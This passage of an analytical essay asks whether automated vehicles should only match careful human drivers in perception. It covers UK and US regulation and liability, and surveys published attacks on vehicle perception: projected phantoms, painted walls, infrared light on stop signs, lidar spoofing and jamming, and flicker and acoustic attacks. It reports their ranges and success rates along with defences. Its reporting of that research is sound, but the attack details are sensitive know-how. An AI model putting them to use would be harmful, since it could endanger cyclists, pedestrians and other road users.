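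Koopman and Widen's main argument against relying on averages is that the law does not accept statistical excuses from people. In their 2024 paper on risk metrics, they write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide", and that 40 years of perfect driving do not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light and causes a crash. They see no reason to treat a computer driver differently because it has halved the death rate. They still think a vehicle must be at least as safe as human drivers overall, but it must also avoid negligent driving in the particular case. Meeting only the first condition may not satisfy the public. In one of their invented examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated vehicle rolled through a stop sign.

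This way of judging suits the stickered stop sign well. A court would compare the vehicle with a careful driver approaching the same sign, and jurors could decide from a photograph whether such a driver would have read it, without having to understand the network. In a product liability claim, the injured person has to prove that the system was defective, which is likely to require expert evidence about how the software works and how else the company could have designed it. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), given to a committee of the US Congress, describes product liability as a last resort that should not be the only option after a vehicle runs a red light.

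The human standard is less fixed than it sounds, though. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, a book chapter, quotes a 1984 report in which the New South Wales Law Reform Commission found that courts had stretched the standard in motor accident cases, and that the need to prove fault had "lost a great deal of [its] original meaning". If courts hold drivers liable for slips that most careful people sometimes make, the driver in the legal test sees better than any real one. A perception test based on real people would then be more lenient than the courts.

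*Self-Driving Vehicles*, a liability advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that scholars are debating a "reasonable computer driver" standard but that American legislatures have not adopted it. A 2026 Missouri bill would have imposed liability for an automated vehicle's negligent driving as well as for its defects. The Reason Foundation opposed the bill as premature, arguing that existing liability law could adapt and that nobody had shown it to be inadequate.

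Utah has taken the opposite approach and made something close to rate parity part of its liability law. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), in effect since 6 May 2026, bar ordinary negligence claims against the makers of fully automated systems. Anyone who claims that such a system is defective must prove that a reasonable and feasible alternative design existed, and that the system causes more injuries "at scale and in the aggregate" than humans doing a similar task would. KPCW (2026), a local radio station, reported that the sponsor wanted to give "some business certainty" to companies planning to deploy vehicles.

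Suppose an automated car in Utah misreads a stickered stop sign and hits a cyclist. She could recover up to $100,000 from the car's registered owner, or from the company that sent it out, without proving negligence or a defect. A court might reduce that sum because the person who applied the stickers was partly responsible. To recover more from the manufacturer, she would have to prove a defect, and her claim would fail if the system reduces injuries overall, even though every careful driver could read the sign. These provisions expire on 1 July 2030 unless the legislature renews them.

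Federal safety regulation in the United States is closer to Koopman and Widen's approach. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the national regulator looks for a pattern of losses it can link to a particular behaviour or design fault, and has not historically weighed that pattern against a vehicle's overall safety. One recall concerned software that let vehicles roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Repeated crashes at signs with stickers on them could form such a pattern, even in a fleet whose average safety record is excellent.

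### Seeing alike or acting as safely

Negligence law judges how somebody drives, and drivers who misread a sign but stop in time for some other reason have usually done nothing wrong. Koopman and Widen likewise write about the behaviour of the computer driver. Their argument supports a rule that the vehicle as a whole must drive safely in any scene where a careful driver would, but it does not by itself establish that the vehicle must read the scene as the driver does.

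Engineering standards also tend to judge the whole vehicle. ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for its task. Koopman and Widen explain that it defines a hazard by the vehicle's behaviour. It assumes that sensors have a limited range, that objects hide one another and that not every radar pulse returns, and still requires the vehicle to be acceptably safe. UN Regulation No. 157 and the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles also judge the whole vehicle, but they compare averages. According to Nolte and colleagues, both treat a risk as unreasonable when the "overall level of risk" is higher than in a competently and carefully driven vehicle.

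A containment rule for perception is stricter than one for the whole vehicle because it forbids misreadings that the rest of the vehicle can compensate for. A car may misread a stop sign and stop anyway because the sign is on its map. It may mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian and still leave plenty of room. But a vehicle can also pass the perception rule and fail the vehicle rule, because good perception does not guarantee good driving.

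| What happens | Containment for perception | Containment for the whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras misread a stickered stop sign, but the car stops because the sign is on its map | Violated | Met |
| The cameras misread the sign and the car drives across the junction | Violated | Violated |
| The system reads the sign correctly, but the planning software fails to stop the car | Met | Violated |
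| The car hits a pedestrian whom a careful driver would also have failed to see and would have hit | Met | Met |

It can be hard to say where perception ends. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that crashed into the back of a long bus with a joint in the middle. The robotaxi had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the back half. Any careful driver would have seen one bus. A test of whether the sensors and networks had detected each half would have found nothing wrong, so a tester has to check the final list of objects to catch this kind of error.

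Even if safe driving is what matters, testing perception separately saves time. A tester can show a perception system many thousands of altered pictures in an afternoon, while driving a car past as many altered signs would take far longer. Hu and colleagues hope that the results of testing against their requirements will serve as evidence in a safety case for the whole system, alongside other evidence.

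The other reason is that the safeguards that correct a misreading can also fail. A car that misreads a stop sign but has the sign on its map relies on the map alone, and an attacker who knows this will look for places where the map is out of date.

The rule for the whole vehicle would therefore make the better legal duty, since it matches how courts treat people and does not punish harmless errors. The perception rule would be more useful as a test within the safety case. For every altered scene that people read correctly and its system does not, the manufacturer would have to fix the error or show why the vehicle would still drive safely. Showing this may be easy for a permanent stop sign that appears on the map. It may be harder for a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning, because the vehicle may have only its cameras to rely on.

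## The case that the human standard is too weak

A manufacturer that fixed every such error would meet the containment requirement, but its vehicle might still see no better than a person on an unlit road, even though better sensors exist. A trick that fools one car may also fool every other car running the same software, and an attacker can choose exactly the scenes in which the standard allows a vehicle to err.

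### Failures that better sensors could prevent

Darkness, glare and camouflage hide things from careful people as well as careless ones. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (2025), a British safety charity, adds inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In its response to the government's 2025 call for evidence, the charity argues that the performance of careful and competent drivers should be "a floor, not a ceiling", because even they have momentary lapses.

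Suppose headlights reveal a pedestrian in dark clothes from 50 metres away, while a lidar can detect the same person from 120 metres. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, gives a typical stopping distance of 73 metres at 60 miles per hour. At that speed the driver would hit the pedestrian, while a vehicle that used the lidar well would stop in time. But a vehicle that did not detect the pedestrian until 50 metres away would still satisfy the containment requirement.

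The gap is smaller if one judges the whole vehicle and not just its perception. Under the Highway Code, drivers should also go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, so a careful driver would not drive at 60 on that road. A vehicle with only cameras could match that driver by slowing down too. The lidar would then let the vehicle travel faster just as safely, and would prevent collisions when even a careful driver misjudges how far ahead the road is clear.

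Extra sensors help less against a genuine speed limit sign moved from another road, though an up-to-date map could reveal that it is in the wrong place. According to the government's summary of responses to the 2025 call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles*, some respondents pointed out that automated vehicles may have information that drivers lack, such as the timing of traffic signals. The complaint that the standard is too weak therefore covers everything a vehicle could know, not just what it could see.

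### Projected people and painted walls

Some of the evidence comes from scenes made to deceive. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues studied "phantoms", flat images that a driver-assistance system treats as real objects. They tested two generations of the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers. When they projected a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla braked. When they briefly hid a road sign in a digital billboard advertisement, the Tesla stopped suddenly in the middle of the road and the Mobileye issued false notifications. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), an image lasting 0.42 seconds reliably tricked the Tesla, and 0.125 seconds was enough to trick the Mobileye.

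These were assistance systems from several years ago, with a driver behind the wheel. It is also doubtful that the phantoms would have deceived people. In an account reproduced by the news site Security Affairs, the team asks readers to judge whether a projected person looks real, but this is no substitute for testing drivers. The security company Kaspersky says the projections' distorted perspective, uneven edges and unnatural colours make them very easy for people to tell from real objects. If that is right, the Tesla's mistake already fails the human standard. A driver who didn't notice the billboard image at all would also have driven on correctly, so the image's brevity doesn't excuse the mistake either.

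Later researchers have made more convincing images. *PHANTOM* (2025) used anamorphic pictures, which are stretched so that they look solid from one viewpoint, and several different detectors mistook them for vehicles. The detectors seemed to respond to details such as wheels and rear edges. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector cast false lane lines onto a track for eight seconds, and the driving model followed them. The paper describes the lines as authentic to both cameras and human observers. That is plausible for a well-made fake, but it is part of the paper's definition of the attack, not a measurement of how people reacted.

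The best-known demonstration with a lidar for comparison is an informal one, the YouTube video *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, published in March 2025 by Mark Rober, an engineer who makes science videos. Rober tested a Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras, against a Lexus fitted with a Luminar lidar. With the Tesla's Autopilot on, both cars stopped for a child-sized dummy when it stood in the road, ran out suddenly, or stood in front of glaring lights. Only the lidar car stopped for the dummy in thick artificial fog and in heavy spray. In the final test, the lidar car stopped for a foam wall with a life-size picture of the road on it, but the Tesla went through the wall at about 40 miles per hour.

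Rober did not use Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. When Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the wall test with that software, an older Model Y again failed to react but a newer Cybertruck stopped. Cameras alone can therefore detect such a wall, at least sometimes. Each result rests on very few runs, and neither man tested how human drivers would respond if they approached the wall without knowing about it.

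Without that baseline, the wall test cannot show whether the human standard is too weak. If most careful drivers would have noticed the picture's edges in time, the Tesla failed the standard, and the test is no evidence that the standard is weak. If the wall would have fooled them too, the Tesla met the standard even though the lidar car showed that the crash was avoidable. The fog and spray are better evidence for the critics, since people see badly through both. But a careful driver would slow down before entering fog, so a car that did not would still fall short of the standard for driving.

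Lidar can be fooled in its own ways. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used an array of six mirrors to deflect laser pulses, so that a test vehicle's lidar reported an obstacle on an empty road. The vehicle, driving itself with a safety driver on board, braked so hard that the researchers thought a following car would probably have hit it. Software may be able to defend against this attack. In the simulated drives of *MirrorGuard* (2026), it removed more than 98% of the false lidar points, and with the mirror tilted at 45 degrees, too few remained to form an object.

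How much a second sensor helps also depends on how the software combines it with the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each independently miss one real obstacle in 100. If the car brakes when either detects something, it misses only one obstacle in 10,000, but a phantom in either sensor will stop it. If it brakes only when both agree, a phantom has to fool both, but the car misses about two real obstacles in 100. The first rule works well against a wall painted to look like open road, because the lidar detects the wall, but it doesn't help against a projected pedestrian. The Teslas that Nassi and colleagues tested braked for a projected pedestrian even though they had a forward radar, which a patch of light would not have fooled.

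More sensors also do not make up for bad software. After the crash described earlier, in which a robotaxi hit an articulated bus, Koopman told Congress that people used to think vehicles with so many sensors would never make such a mistake. The case for requiring better-than-human perception is therefore stronger if the standard specifies results, such as stopping for a pedestrian in the dark, rather than particular equipment.

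### One mistake in every car

A false lane marking that deceives one careful driver may not deceive the next, who sits higher, knows the road or is looking elsewhere. Cars with the same software are much more alike. One limitation that respondents to the 2025 call for evidence raised was that automated vehicles may vary less than people and so be "consistently wrong in certain scenarios".

The containment requirement can excuse vehicles that make more errors than careful drivers would. Suppose a false marking would mislead 60% of careful drivers. A tester who goes by what most careful drivers would do will excuse a vehicle that follows the marking. Of 1,000 careful drivers who pass it, about 600 will follow it, but all 1,000 identical vehicles may do so. If all of them do, the requirement will have allowed two-thirds more errors than the drivers would have made.

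A stricter version of the standard would compare error rates separately for each scene. A fleet that misread a scene every time would pass on that scene only if every careful driver misread it too. This would address the larger number of errors, but the errors could still happen together. If somebody spread the trick online, a thousand vehicles in different towns could fail on the same afternoon, and the emergency services would have to deal with the results all at once.

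The evidence is mixed on whether a trick that fools one model of car will fool others. When Wang and colleagues tested production cars, two attacks worked every time but only on one model, which suggests that a trick may be very reliable on one model and still fail on its competitors. *PHANTOM* found that its illusions transferred well between detectors, and attributes this to a shared way of extracting visual features. If that is right, buying cars from several manufacturers would give a country less protection than it seems to. However, the detectors in *PHANTOM* were research models, and Wang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about how much would carry over to production cars.

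Identical software also makes mistakes easier to correct. A manufacturer that discovers a trick can send a fix to all its vehicles, whereas each new driver can fall for the same misleading junction. Several respondents in 2025 saw learning across a fleet as part of a standard higher than the human one. In its 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, the government left such learning out of the draft safety principles, reasoning that a vehicle's authorisation conditions could require companies to update their software and share what they learn. The harm would still depend on how many vehicles encounter the trick before someone reports it and how long the fix takes.

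### Scenes an attacker can choose

In the previous section's invented example, drivers misread 200 of 10,000 road signs, so a standard that allowed a vehicle to misread the same signs would allow errors on only 2% of signs in ordinary traffic. An attacker can raise that figure to 100% for everyone who passes a particular place by building a scene that deceives people as well as machines. Containment guarantees only that the system will do no worse than the driver, so it gives no protection against such a scene.

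Attackers could even use the standard to choose their methods. It gives a manufacturer no regulatory reason to test scenes that would also fool a careful human driver, so its vehicles may be weakest there. Someone who wanted to stop a robotaxi could make a good copy of a "road closed" sign instead of designing a sticker pattern that only a machine would misread.

A defender of the standard can answer that anybody could fool human drivers with a convincing fake road today, and few people do. Criminal law also deals with such attacks more easily than with stickers, because the danger of a fake road is obvious to a reasonable person. But people have more reason to work on a trick that fools a whole fleet than on one that fools some of the drivers at one junction, and they may feel freer to torment a machine. David Wong, of the British motor industry's trade body, told the House of Commons Transport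 Committee about a trial in another European country where people had been "playing chicken" with automated vehicles because they knew the vehicles would stop (*Self-driving vehicles*, 2023). Until large numbers of these vehicles are on the road, we can only guess how often people would go further and build convincing traps.

### The British dispute over the level

The British government has been consulting since 2022 on whether the human standard is high enough. Its first consultation drew 74 responses. Officials could tell how 66 of them viewed the proposal, and judged 56% of these positive, 39% negative and 5% neutral. Among organisations and other bodies that represented several interests, 73% were positive. According to the government's account, none of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Some understood it to be less demanding than ministers intended, and others wanted a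 higher one.

These figures do not measure national opinion, because respondents chose to take part and officials had to infer their attitudes from open-ended answers. The law firm Kennedys agreed with the proposal but wanted a standard higher than equivalence "wherever possible". Cycling UK (2022) complained that prosecutors and courts already misunderstand and misapply the "competent and careful" test in driving cases. If so, the standard could be more lenient in practice than it sounds.

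In 2023 the Transport Committee called the government's ambition "too weak and too vague". One witness, Ed Houghton of the consultancy DG Cities, said people in his research wanted self-driving vehicles to be twice or ten times as safe before they would use them. The government rejected the criticism (Highways News, *Government rejects claims driverless safety rules are "too weak and too vague"*).

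The 2025 call for evidence received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, and 58 respondents addressed the implications of a standard equal to careful and competent drivers. The government's summary doesn't include the number who found the standard too low, but it lists their reasons. They thought that it implied accepting the current number of deaths, that it was unambitious for machines that can detect more than people and never get distracted, and that the public would expect machines to be much safer. Others thought it was a realistic balance between safety and early use.

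Members of the public were more favourable. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops, three for drivers and three for non-drivers, with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most participants supported the standard, but only once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver. The organisers had shown them a graph that presented the careful and competent driver as a "golden standard", and thought this might have produced more support than the phrase alone would have. Participants also tended to assume that such a driver would have avoided the incidents described to them.

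It is therefore not clear that the public endorsed the government's proposed standard. The researchers recommended criteria that would make the standard equivalent to only "the very best drivers", a much smaller group than all sober and attentive drivers. One participant in Norfolk, a non-driver, wanted an even higher standard, because a technology meant to reduce deaths has "got to be the best".

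Responses to the 2026 draft continued the argument. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transportation, said automated vehicles should do more than match careful drivers and measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK called the draft a sensible foundation but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee noted public demand for greater reassurance and doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets.

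Almost all of this concerns safety in general. Nobody in these exercises asked people whether a vehicle should be allowed to fall for a trick that would also deceive a careful driver. The answers show that many people want machines to use their advantages over human drivers, but this only suggests what they might say about a trick such as a painted wall.

### How good are the replies?

The government first defends the standard by pointing out that a careful and competent driver is already safer than the average driver. This matters for crash rates but has little bearing on perception, because even sober, attentive drivers cannot see an unlit pedestrian beyond the reach of their headlights.

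Ministers also argue that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, made the same complaint about the existing standard, objecting that the UN's "competent and careful" level "lacks objective measurement criteria". A higher standard for perception may be easier to measure, because it needs no comparison with people. A regulator could require a vehicle to detect a dark-clothed dummy from a given distance on an unlit track, or to tell a printed wall from an open road. One suggestion in the 2025 responses was that vehicles should react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a driver.

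The harm from delay is a more serious objection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that vehicles that match careful drivers would prevent 100 deaths a year, and that a stricter rule would raise this to 120 but delay the vehicles by two years. The delay would lead to 200 deaths that could have been prevented, and the stricter rule would take ten years to make up for them. The real numbers are disputed. The government's consultation paper cites human error as a factor in 88% of collisions recorded in 2020, whereas the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents puts driver or rider error at 61% of injury collisions in 2023. Neither figure is the share that automated vehicles would prevent, because they will make new errors.

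The charity accepts that a higher standard may cause delay but thinks it better to "get it right first time", because serious incidents could halt deployment and damage public trust. That reasoning has some merit when applied to deception, since the public would be slow to forget a video of several robotaxis driving into the same painted wall. But the delay depends on the rule. A few extra tests of night vision would presumably take much less time than proving that a whole vehicle is safer than the best drivers.

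Defenders of the standard can still reply that it is a minimum, which manufacturers are free to exceed. In its response to the 2022 consultation, the government added that companies would be accountable to that minimum "in every scenario", and that the minimum could rise as technology improves. How regulators interpret the standard will determine whether this gives manufacturers any reason to pay for sensors that outperform people.

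Under rate parity, lidar helps a vehicle meet the standard, because every pedestrian it detects in the dark improves the vehicle's overall record and allows more errors elsewhere. Under containment, those detections do not count, since drivers miss the same pedestrians. Lidar would still help in daylight by detecting solid objects that people can see but a camera network overlooks. However, it would also introduce new errors. A driver has no reason to brake for the false obstacle that the mirrors create, so a lidar vehicle that stops for it violates containment, while a camera vehicle without lidar would probably drive past.

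Manufacturers have other reasons to fit better sensors, including insurance costs, lawsuits and reputation. Waymo uses lidar and Tesla does not, which suggests that companies weigh these reasons differently. A regulator who wanted every vehicle to detect more than people do would have to mandate it, either through a separate requirement for scenes in which people fail or by raising the minimum once suitable sensors were cheap and common.

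## The case that the human standard is too strong against attacks no one can see

People cannot sense infrared light or false laser pulses, so neither changes how a driver reads a stop sign. The scene stays in H, the set of scenes that a careful driver reads correctly, however an attacker uses these signals. The containment requirement therefore treats every error the signals cause as a failure by the vehicle.

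If a sign has so much paint on it that people can't read it either, the requirement excuses the vehicle for misreading it. Attacks with infrared light never reach that point, because people can't see the light however much an attacker adds. The vehicle therefore has to withstand these attacks whether the device costs $50 or $5 million, and whether they happen every week or nobody will ever try them.

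A manufacturer would probably also struggle to prove that its vehicle meets this demand. If an attack works with probability p each time a car passes, and the passes are independent, the chance of n passes without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When Wang and colleagues tested stickers on production cars, they made three runs for each combination of car, sign and attack. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 passes without an error to rule out, with 95% confidence, an attack that works once in 1,000 passes. Those passes would cover only one pattern on one sign in one kind of light. No one has shown that a deployed system is immune to every invisible attack.

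### Infrared light on signs

A filter can stop infrared light from reaching a camera's sensor, but many vehicles do not have one. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, explain that filters add cost and make cameras worse in poor light and at detecting lane markings. They give the Tesla Model 3 as an example of a car without the filter, and mention Mobileye and Mercedes systems that remain sensitive to infrared.

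The team projected infrared patterns onto real signs and filmed them with unfiltered cameras. All ten patterns meant to make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign worked, indoors and in an outdoor car park, with the camera about four metres away. When the team drove past the sign, the attack succeeded in 96% of video frames at 10 km/h and about 85% at 30 km/h, the fastest they could safely go. They tested a research network on cropped pictures, not any manufacturer's software.

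The light also favoured the attack. The sign received an average of 1,000 lux in the outdoor test, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on the sunny afternoons of their own tests. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, the attack weakened as the surroundings grew brighter, so their results are good evidence about dull or fading light but not about midday in summer.

The infrared display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* doesn't work in bright daylight either, because the camera's exposures are then too short to capture the whole pattern. The researchers tested it on 12 networks. Most misread the stop sign from 20 metres away, but most read it correctly from 5 metres. A car that first recognises the sign at 5 metres may not stop in time, since the Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 12 metres at 20 miles per hour.

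### False lidar returns

An attacker can fire laser light at a lidar to add returns from an object that isn't there, or to swamp the real returns so that an object disappears. Early attacks of this kind did not necessarily fool a complete perception system. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed existing attack signals against the software of the Baidu Apollo driving platform and created no false obstacles.

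By 2025 the attacks had become much stronger. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list earlier experiments with a range of at most 15 metres and targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. Their own equipment could aim at a car's lidar from 110 metres away while a person drove the car towards it at 60 km/h on a private road. Without the attack, the detector found a pedestrian standing beside the lane in every frame between 40 and 10 metres. With it, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away, which the team gives as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

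Some newer lidars mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own returns. Sato and colleagues developed a second attack for these and report that it always succeeded at 60 km/h until the car was 40 metres from the pedestrian. Between 30 and 20 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in 50% of frames during the attack and 51% without it, so the attack seems to have added nothing to the detector's ordinary failures.

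The team also attacked a small test vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. In a normal run, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car at about 5 km/h. In another test, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The vehicle's lidar had a predictable scanning pattern, which makes false objects easier to create, and the researchers acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have defences of their own.

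According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), existing defences are not enough to stop a jammed lidar from missing pedestrians. Once the lidar has turned its signals into a point cloud, software cannot tell the false points from the real ones. The paper therefore proposes recovering the scene from the raw signals instead.

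### Flickering light and sound

Flicker attacks exploit the row-by-row exposure described earlier, which turns the light of a rapidly flickering lamp into stripes across the picture. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used this to make networks misclassify objects, and *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) reproduced a similar attack on seven cameras. The method is harder to use on a moving car because the stripes tend to roll up or down the picture. According to *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an attacker has to match the flicker to the particular camera and estimate in real time where the sign is in its view. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) points out that people can see the extra light even if they cannot see it flicker, so the attack may not be wholly invisible.

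A more recent attack works on cameras that merge several exposures taken in quick succession to capture scenes with both bright and dark areas. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, pulsed a light so that it affected some exposures more than others, which could make the merged picture too dark or too bright. They tested eight cameras, including one in a driver-assistance device running the OpenPilot software. With the device stationary, the area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23% of frames, and the screen stopped displaying a path. Their simulations suggest the attack works best at short range, in low light and with the lamp pointing almost straight at the camera.

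Domeke and colleagues do not claim that their light is invisible to people. A driver would probably notice a flashing lamp and still see the cone. The attack counts as invisible only if the term refers to the damage to the picture rather than to the lamp.

Sound can blur the picture from a camera with a stabiliser, which senses how the camera is moving and shifts the lens or the image sensor to compensate. Sound at the right frequency makes the stabiliser respond to movement that isn't happening. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ji and colleagues used ultrasound in 2021 to make object detectors fail nearly every time, though such high frequencies fade quickly in air.

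Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues used lower frequencies, which travel further. They fixed a webcam without a stabiliser to a loudspeaker and pointed it at 100 pictures on a monitor. The detection rate fell by nearly 10% in two frequency bands. But the speaker shook the attached camera directly, so the experiment is weak evidence about sound coming from the roadside. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) explains that such attacks also have physical limits, because the sound must be close to a resonant frequency of the motion sensor and stabilisers typically cannot shift the picture by more than 1% to 3% of its width.

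### From the laboratory to cars on sale

None of the infrared and lidar experiments above attacked the driving system of a production car. The closest check on how well laboratory results carry over is Wang and colleagues' work on commercial sign recognition. The three sticker methods had an average reported success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar research models in their original papers, but only two of the 30 combinations described earlier worked on production cars. One method had previously worked on an unidentified commercial car but failed on all four cars in this test.

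This is a good reason to doubt high success rates from laboratories, but it does not automatically apply to invisible attacks. Wang and colleagues tested visible stickers at 5 miles per hour and judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver. A sticker has to exploit how a particular network interprets an image. Jamming a lidar removes the data before any network receives it, so changing the network may help much less against jamming.

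The memory that Wang and colleagues found in three of the cars would make some infrared attacks harder. When they took such memory into account, the success rates of some published methods fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. In Zimmer and colleagues' test at 30 km/h, the attack failed in about 15% of frames. If the network read the stop sign correctly in even a few of those, a car with memory might have retained the correct reading. That depends on how many correct frames the car needs before it accepts a sign, which manufacturers do not generally publish.

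The evidence therefore supports the complaint that manufacturers would have to guarantee something nobody has yet tested properly, but it does not establish the stronger claim that production cars are easy to fool with invisible signals.

### One stop sign, three readings of the standard

Suppose somebody hides an infrared lamp near a stop sign in an English town at dusk. Human drivers see an ordinary stop sign. An authorised automated vehicle with an unfiltered camera classifies it as a speed limit sign, drives across the junction and injures a cyclist. The human standard could have required different things of the vehicle, depending on how one specifies the comparison with a human driver.

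#### The vehicle must stop because a driver would

In the simplest comparison, a careful driver approaching the same junction would have seen the sign and stopped, so the vehicle should have stopped too. This fits the definition of a traffic infraction in the Automated Vehicles Act. The cyclist would favour this reading, and a minister could adopt it when deciding whether to penalise the company.

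The manufacturer would have to prevent the error whatever equipment the attacker used. This is easier for the infrared sign than for lidar. A filter would remove the sign's infrared signal, but lidar has to admit light of the wavelength it sends out, so a filter cannot block an attacker who uses the same wavelength.

This reading is easier to apply after a crash than before one, because an investigator has to consider only one sign and one lamp, while an official deciding whether to authorise the vehicle would have to consider every signal anyone might use against it. The official would also face the problem of proof described above.

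#### The vehicle is like a dazzled driver

The manufacturer could object that this comparison gives the driver an unfair advantage, because the attacker interfered with the vehicle's sensors but not with the driver's eyes. A fairer comparison might be with a driver whose eyes are also under attack, such as one dazzled by a laser, whom nobody would expect to read a stop sign.

But people expect a dazzled driver to react. The Highway Code tells drivers dazzled by oncoming headlights to slow down and, if necessary, stop. Sato and colleagues make a similar suggestion for vehicles with a jammed lidar, noting that people advise human drivers to slow down when uncertain. On this reading, the manufacturer must make the vehicle notice the interference and respond safely, but need not make the sensors immune. A regulator could find some support for this in principle 9 of the draft Statement of Safety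 Principles, which says vehicles should recognise their limits, although neither the draft nor the Act mentions a dazzled driver.

The analogy with a dazzled driver works well for a jammed lidar. Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognise the random pattern of points their attack produces. The analogy also suits Domeke and colleagues' darkened pictures. It works badly for the infrared stop sign, because dazzled drivers know they cannot see, whereas this vehicle has a clear picture and misreads the sign with high confidence. A closer human equivalent would be a driver who hallucinates a speed limit sign, and there is no established idea of how a careful driver behaves while hallucinating.

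To meet the standard, the manufacturer would need software that detects the infrared light itself. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* describes a method that looks for the unusual colour such light leaves around bright areas. It recognised between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, with only two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images. Zimmer and colleagues' method counts the shapes on a sign, because their attack patterns add many extra edges. It reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% in still images but only to 25% in images from a moving car.

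Slowing down or stopping also gives some attackers what they want. Someone who only wants to block a street could keep a cautious vehicle waiting as long as the interference continues. A human driver in that position could look away from the laser, get out or ask for help.

#### The attack is a matter for security rules

Security engineers might take the lamp out of the driving standard and treat it as a cyber threat under UN Regulation No. 155, although, as explained earlier, the regulation fits changes to a scene poorly. Manufacturers can support their work under that regulation with ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cyber security. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains that engineers using the standard rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain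 the risk.

Under this approach, the manufacturer would have to consider the infrared lamp and justify its decision. It might fit a filter, or it might conclude that the attack is unlikely and accept the risk. The vehicle could then drive through the stop sign even though the manufacturer had broken no security rule. An authority that approves vehicle types could agree to this more readily than to an unlimited promise. The cyclist would have less reason to agree, because this approach no longer compares the vehicle with a human driver.

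The ratings may also miss how likely a vehicle is to detect an attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) points out that two attacks can receive the same risk value even if the vehicle would detect one far more often than the other. A vehicle that detects a jammed lidar can slow down, but nothing prompts it to do so when it confidently misreads a stop sign. The stop sign attack therefore deserves more attention, even when both score the same for harm and feasibility.

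### Does the victim care which signal it was?

The cyclist's injuries are the same whether the attacker used stickers or infrared light. This is a strong objection to any rule that completely excuses invisible attacks, particularly when the manufacturer chose a camera without an infrared filter, since the driver at the junction could not choose which light their eyes would detect. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security in automated vehicles, also traces vulnerabilities to design decisions about image sensors, such as row-by-row exposure.

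The objection is less persuasive as an argument that vehicles must be immune to every attack. If a vandal cuts a car's brake lines, the person the car hits is just as innocent, but nobody concludes that manufacturers must make brakes that no vandal could cut. The law can compensate victims without requiring that. Utah's scheme, described earlier, allows limited compensation without proof of a defect in the vehicle.

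### What filters and other sensors can do

Some invisible attacks have simple remedies. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, two networks misread every image of an attacked sign from an unfiltered camera. With an infrared filter on the same type of camera, both networks read every image correctly. But the filter makes the camera see less well at night, which could itself lead to crashes. A manufacturer could avoid some of this loss by fitting both filtered and unfiltered cameras and comparing their readings of a sign.

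Other sensors can help in the same way. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, used false lidar data to corrupt a system's estimate of its position. They could detect the attack by comparing that estimate with one from motion sensors, which lasers do not affect. *Banshee* (2026), on sound attacks against stabilised tracking cameras, suggests comparing the motion sensor's readings with the movement visible in the images.

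A second sensor does not help if the software gives it too little weight. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks to their effects on driving, describes how hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a collision when lidar data dominates the combined result. Sato and colleagues think combining different types of sensor generally makes a vehicle more robust but is far from a sufficient defence. An attacker can also target more than one sensor. Lidar cannot read signs, so the vehicle in the stop sign example would need another camera or an accurate map.

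### Limiting the demand to attackers of stated means

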